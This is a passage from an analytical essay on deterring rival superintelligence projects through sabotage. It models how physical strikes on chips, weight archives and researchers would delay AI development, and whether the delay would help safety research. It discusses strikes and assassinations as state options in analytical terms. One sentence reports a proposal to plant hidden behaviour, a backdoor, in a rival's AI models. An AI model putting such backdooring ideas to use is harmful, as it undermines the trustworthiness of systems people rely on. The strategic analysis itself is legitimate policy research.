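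Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised another objection, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state gains little by giving in because stopping its own project is about as bad as losing it to an attack. The better a state's archives, the less it has to fear from an attack, because it may keep its weights even if it loses its chips. The threat would keep some of its force, since giving in would save clusters worth billions of dollars.

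Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reviewed the debate and estimated a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, Delaney gave a 60% chance that China would attack in ways that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney described as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But the second step already includes the delay, so the chance of a six-month delay is 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also gives up the race. These are one researcher's guesses, but they illustrate how an attack can cause a delay without deterring anyone.

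### The reply, and the comparison with Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja answered that sabotage does not have to stop a project permanently to be useful. A rival determined to continue would have to spend money and effort protecting its clusters, which would leave less for research. It might choose less risky methods if other states made clear they would attack projects that used the riskiest ones. If it ignored every warning, the other states would know its intentions were hostile. The aim is to delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can set up a more stable system based on inspections.

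They compared this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, in which the attacker acts before the weapon exists and expects to have to act again. Stuxnet, an early case, probably delayed Iran by less than two years.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, including Natanz and an underground plant at Fordow, heavily damaging buildings and machinery. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, but for months afterwards it could not verify where that uranium was. Enriching uranium to 60% is most of the work of making it bomb-grade, so the stock preserves that work much as a set of weights preserves the work of training. American estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months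 to about two years. The agency's director thought Iran could be enriching again within months.

The comparison with Iran makes the attacker's task look easier in one respect, because nobody can copy uranium. An attacker that found and destroyed Iran's single stock, which inspectors had measured, would have undone years of work. A developer can have a dozen tapes of the same model, and no inspector has counted them. But in both cases the owner needs equipment to use what survived. Iran would need centrifuges and a workshop to turn its uranium into a weapon, and a developer would need chips to run its model.

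### A model of strikes on computing power

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how long physical strikes would delay the United States or China in reaching a given level of AI. That level is defined by the "effective compute" needed to train it, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Halving the operations needed for a given result therefore doubles a developer's effective compute. The model uses forecasts of how many chips each country will have and how quickly algorithms will improve. In the model, China's share of the world's AI compute starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the strike. The model then removes chips and calculates how much later the country reaches the target.

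| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, on data centres | 50–90% of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, on the supply chain | The leading chip factories | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but little effect late in development |
| Medium | Both at once | Similar peak, but the strikes stay useful for longer |
| Maximal | 90% of existing compute, then 90% of new compute every month | Much longer delays |

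Strikes on data centres alone achieve so little because most of the compute a country will have in a few years has not been built yet. Suppose a country's compute doubles every year and an attacker destroys 90% of it, but the factories keep to their schedule. A year later the country has 1.1 times its pre-strike compute instead of twice as much, which puts it about ten months behind schedule. After two years it has 3.1 times as much instead of four times, and is less than five months behind. After three years it is about two months behind.

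If the attacker also destroys 90% of every new delivery, the country always has a tenth of the compute it would have had. If compute would otherwise double every year, that puts the country about 3.3 years behind, and the attacker would have to keep bombing for the delay to last. This estimate leaves out better algorithms, which the full model includes.

The model's author suggests treating physical sabotage as a delay of roughly one to five years. For attacks in the final year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years. By then the targeted country has already installed most of the chips it needs, and its AIs are improving the algorithms so quickly that it can do more with whatever chips survive. Strikes work best early, when destroying a few factories would prevent most future chips from being made, but that is also when governments have the least evidence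 that such an extreme act is needed.

Even a limited campaign would involve several dozen targets, and some sites would need more than one hit. Ukraine's attacks on three Yandex data centres over four days were much smaller. The author considers a first strike by China close to infeasible because the United States contains many more targets and China is less able to attack at long range. Destroying the factories that supply American developers would also cut off many of the chips that China buys or smuggles.

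### Pooling the chips that survive

After an attack, a government could take over the surviving chips and give them to its best developer. In the model, the leading company receives 90% of what remains and 90% of whatever the country builds later, and uses all of it for research and training. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike.

As a rough example, suppose the leading company has 20% of the country's compute and spends 37% of that on serving customers, the share the model starts from. That leaves 12.6% of the country's compute for research. An attacker then destroys 90% of the country's compute, and the government gives the company nine-tenths of what remains. The company now has 9% of the original total for research, so it has lost less than a third of its research compute. If the strike had destroyed only half of the country's compute, the company would have 45% for research,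 more than three times what it had before.

For the same reason, the author warns that a blockade of Taiwan, where the leading chip factories are, could backfire on China by frightening the American government into pooling chips that had been spread across many companies.

But pooling chips is of little use at first unless the company that receives them has archives of its model weights, code and training data. The government can give a company 10,000 chips that belonged to a bank or a rival, but if the attacker destroyed the only copies of these files, the company would have to use the chips to rebuild what it had lost.

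### What the model leaves out

The model counts only compute. It has no step in which the attacker erases weights, destroys training data or harms staff, so in effect it assumes that all of these survive. That assumption matters most in the scenarios with the shortest delays, where the surviving chips are so valuable partly because they run AIs that do research. Without any weights, the developer would have no such AIs until it trained or downloaded some.

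Other simplifications have the opposite effect. The model assumes that the country keeps building at its planned pace, although investors and insurers might refuse to pay for buildings that a rival is bombing. The author thinks a government might step in if it considered AI important enough. The forecasts of algorithmic progress are also very uncertain, so the range of one to five years is only a rough guide. The finding that strikes lose their effect unless they continue is more robust, because it depends on little more than rapid growth in the chip supply.

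### Retraining with a tenth of the chips

A developer with a surviving copy of the weights doesn't have to repeat the training run. For a model that needs 10^26 operations to train, that run takes about 29 days on a cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If a strike leaves 10,000 of the chips, the same run takes about 290 days.

A developer with a copy of the weights does not have to wait for that run. It can load the model onto the surviving chips within days, although it can serve fewer users because it can run only about 400 copies instead of 4,000. Chips that serve the model can't train a new one at the same time. If the developer used half of them for each purpose, the next training run would take 580 days.

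| What the strike destroys | When the old model is back in use | How long the next run of this size takes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It never stops | 29 days |
| Every copy of the weights | After 29 days of retraining | 29 days |
| 90% of the chips | Within days | 290 days |
| Both | After 290 days of retraining | 290 days |

The second row describes a purely digital strike that reached even the offline copies, and the third describes a bombing campaign that missed them. An archive saves the developer 29 days if its chips are intact and ten times as long, 290 days, if it has lost most of them. If the strike destroyed 99% of the chips, retraining would take almost eight years, and the developer would do better to wait for new chips.

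In the last row, a sensible developer would use its 290 days to train a better model instead of retraining the old one. It would have no model of its own during that time, but it could use an open-weight one.

The retraining figures assume the developer still has its training data and code. They also cover only one large run, while developers now do several further rounds of training before releasing a model. Copying the finished weights to tape preserves the results of those rounds too.

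If a strike interrupts a training run, a checkpoint is worth nearly as much as finished weights. Suppose the attack comes on day 20 of the 29-day run and the newest offline checkpoint is from day 14. The developer has about 15 days of training left at full speed, or around 150 days on a tenth of the chips. Without the checkpoint, the run would take 290 days on those remaining chips. In this case, the optimizer state stored on a few tape cartridges would save nearly five months.

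### Better methods during the wait

The longer the developer puts off a rerun, the less computing it needs, because algorithms keep improving. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a rerun that began a year after the strike would take about 48 days on the 10,000 surviving chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, cites an older estimate of about threefold a year for language models from 2012 to 2023. At that slower rate, the same rerun would take about 96 days.

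However, a developer that waits a year for a 48-day run finishes after 413 days, compared with 290 if it starts at once. With sixfold progress a year, the best plan is to wait about ten weeks and then start, finishing after about 275 days. That saves two weeks, which is hardly worth the trouble. With threefold progress, waiting saves no time.

Better methods help the developer's rivals too. Those that kept their clusters could use the same year to train models with six times as much effective compute, even if they bought no new chips. The developer would need less compute to recover its old model but would be further behind its rivals. The sixfold rate might fall after a large strike, because researchers need chips to test new ideas. For this reason, algorithmic progress in the 2026 strike model slows when a country loses compute.

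### What staff know

Know-how lets a developer build new models, whereas weights give their owner only one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this know-how "algorithmic insights" and include in it model design, data-cleaning methods and training tricks. They point out that these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. That makes them hard to protect from theft and also hard to destroy.

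Some insights are small enough to pass on in conversation. Experts at a workshop for the RAND report said that even the idea behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, could have leaked in an overheard phone call. A complete training system, however, can take tens of thousands of lines of code. If every copy were lost, the engineers who wrote it would remember how it worked but would have to write it again.

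Know-how matters for recovery because the final training run is only part of the cost of a model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final run for its V3 model used $5.6 million of computing, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimate its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, but DeepSeek also used that hardware for other work, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A developer that remembers which experiments failed can skip them when it rebuilds. If it has lost both its records and its researchers, it might have to repeat many of them on far fewer chips.

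An attacker could also try to destroy know-how by killing the people who have it. Delaney lists assassinations of leading researchers among the possible forms of sabotage, between covert damage to data centres and missile strikes. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. But hundreds of employees may know an AI company's methods, and many of them have worked for its competitors. Killing a few leading researchers would probably slow the company down and lead to retaliation, but destroy little knowledge that others lack.

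Secrecy could make a developer's methods easier to destroy. To prevent theft, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge among employees so that few know the whole method. Suppose a method has five essential parts and each employee has a 10% chance of being unavailable after a strike. If only one person knows each part, the company has a 41% chance of losing at least one part. If four people know each part, the chance is about 0.05%. As with weights, the developer can guard against both theft and loss by keeping an encrypted written record offline and splitting the key among several people.

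Whatever survives a strike can also help a developer rebuild what was lost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, so an archived model preserves part of what the staff knew. A capable model could also help rewrite lost code. If the archive is gone, staff who know the methods can train a new model. An attacker would have to destroy the chips, the archives and most of the know-how together to make a developer start over.

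### Whether the time gained is useful

A delay is valuable only if someone uses it, and one common hope is that researchers would use it to work out how to keep advanced AI under control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they describe an argument against this hope. Alignment research may depend on having advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI may also slow safety work.

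That argument is weaker if archives survive. After a strike that destroyed 90% of the clusters but missed the tapes, researchers could still run hundreds of copies of the best existing model and experiment on it, while the next model would take ten times as long to train. If the strike had erased the archives too, they would have only older or open models to study. An attacker that wanted time for safety research would have a reason to leave the archives alone, unless the archived models were too dangerous to keep.

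The greater worry in the strike model is how the victim would react. A government that had just lost its data centres would probably scatter its AI projects among protected sites, put them under military control and give priority to abilities that could defeat the attacker. It would be less likely to share safety research or slow down voluntarily. An attack would also make it less likely that the winner of the race would treat the attacker generously.

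Suppose superintelligence is a year away and a strike postpones it by two years. If safety research continued at its normal pace, the strike would triple the time available for it. But if the projects went into hiding and safety work fell to a third of its normal pace, three years would produce only as much research as one year at the normal pace. If the pace fell further, the world would be less prepared than it would have been without the strike.

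Hendrycks and Khoja expect hiding a project to help the attacker, because protecting it takes money and time that the rival could have spent on AI. Delaney makes a similar point and adds that an attacker might plant hidden behaviour in the rival's models, or merely claim to have done so, to make the rival hesitate to trust them with military work. The training example supports the point about lost time. A secret site with 10,000 chips would need more than 10 megawatts of power and about 290 days for a run that an open site with 100,000 chips could finish in a month.

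An archive would make a hidden project much more useful to its owner, however. The project could load the best model that existed before the strike and put it to work on research straight away, instead of beginning with a 290-day run. The attacker would also know less about the project's progress than before. With an open data centre, the attacker could count the chips by satellite or through spies and judge when another strike might be necessary. After driving the project into hiding, the attacker might strike too late or bomb a site that had nothing to do with AI.

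States might instead use the delay to negotiate, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope. Inspectors could check how many chips each side had and how it was using them, but they could not confirm that either side had deleted its last copy of a model. An agreement to give up an existing model would therefore depend largely on trust.

Abecassis prefers a much earlier limit, such as one on making advanced chips or amassing them in data centres. Other states could detect a breach more easily and respond before a dangerous model existed. If they wait until a model has proved dangerous, its owner may already have a copy on tape.
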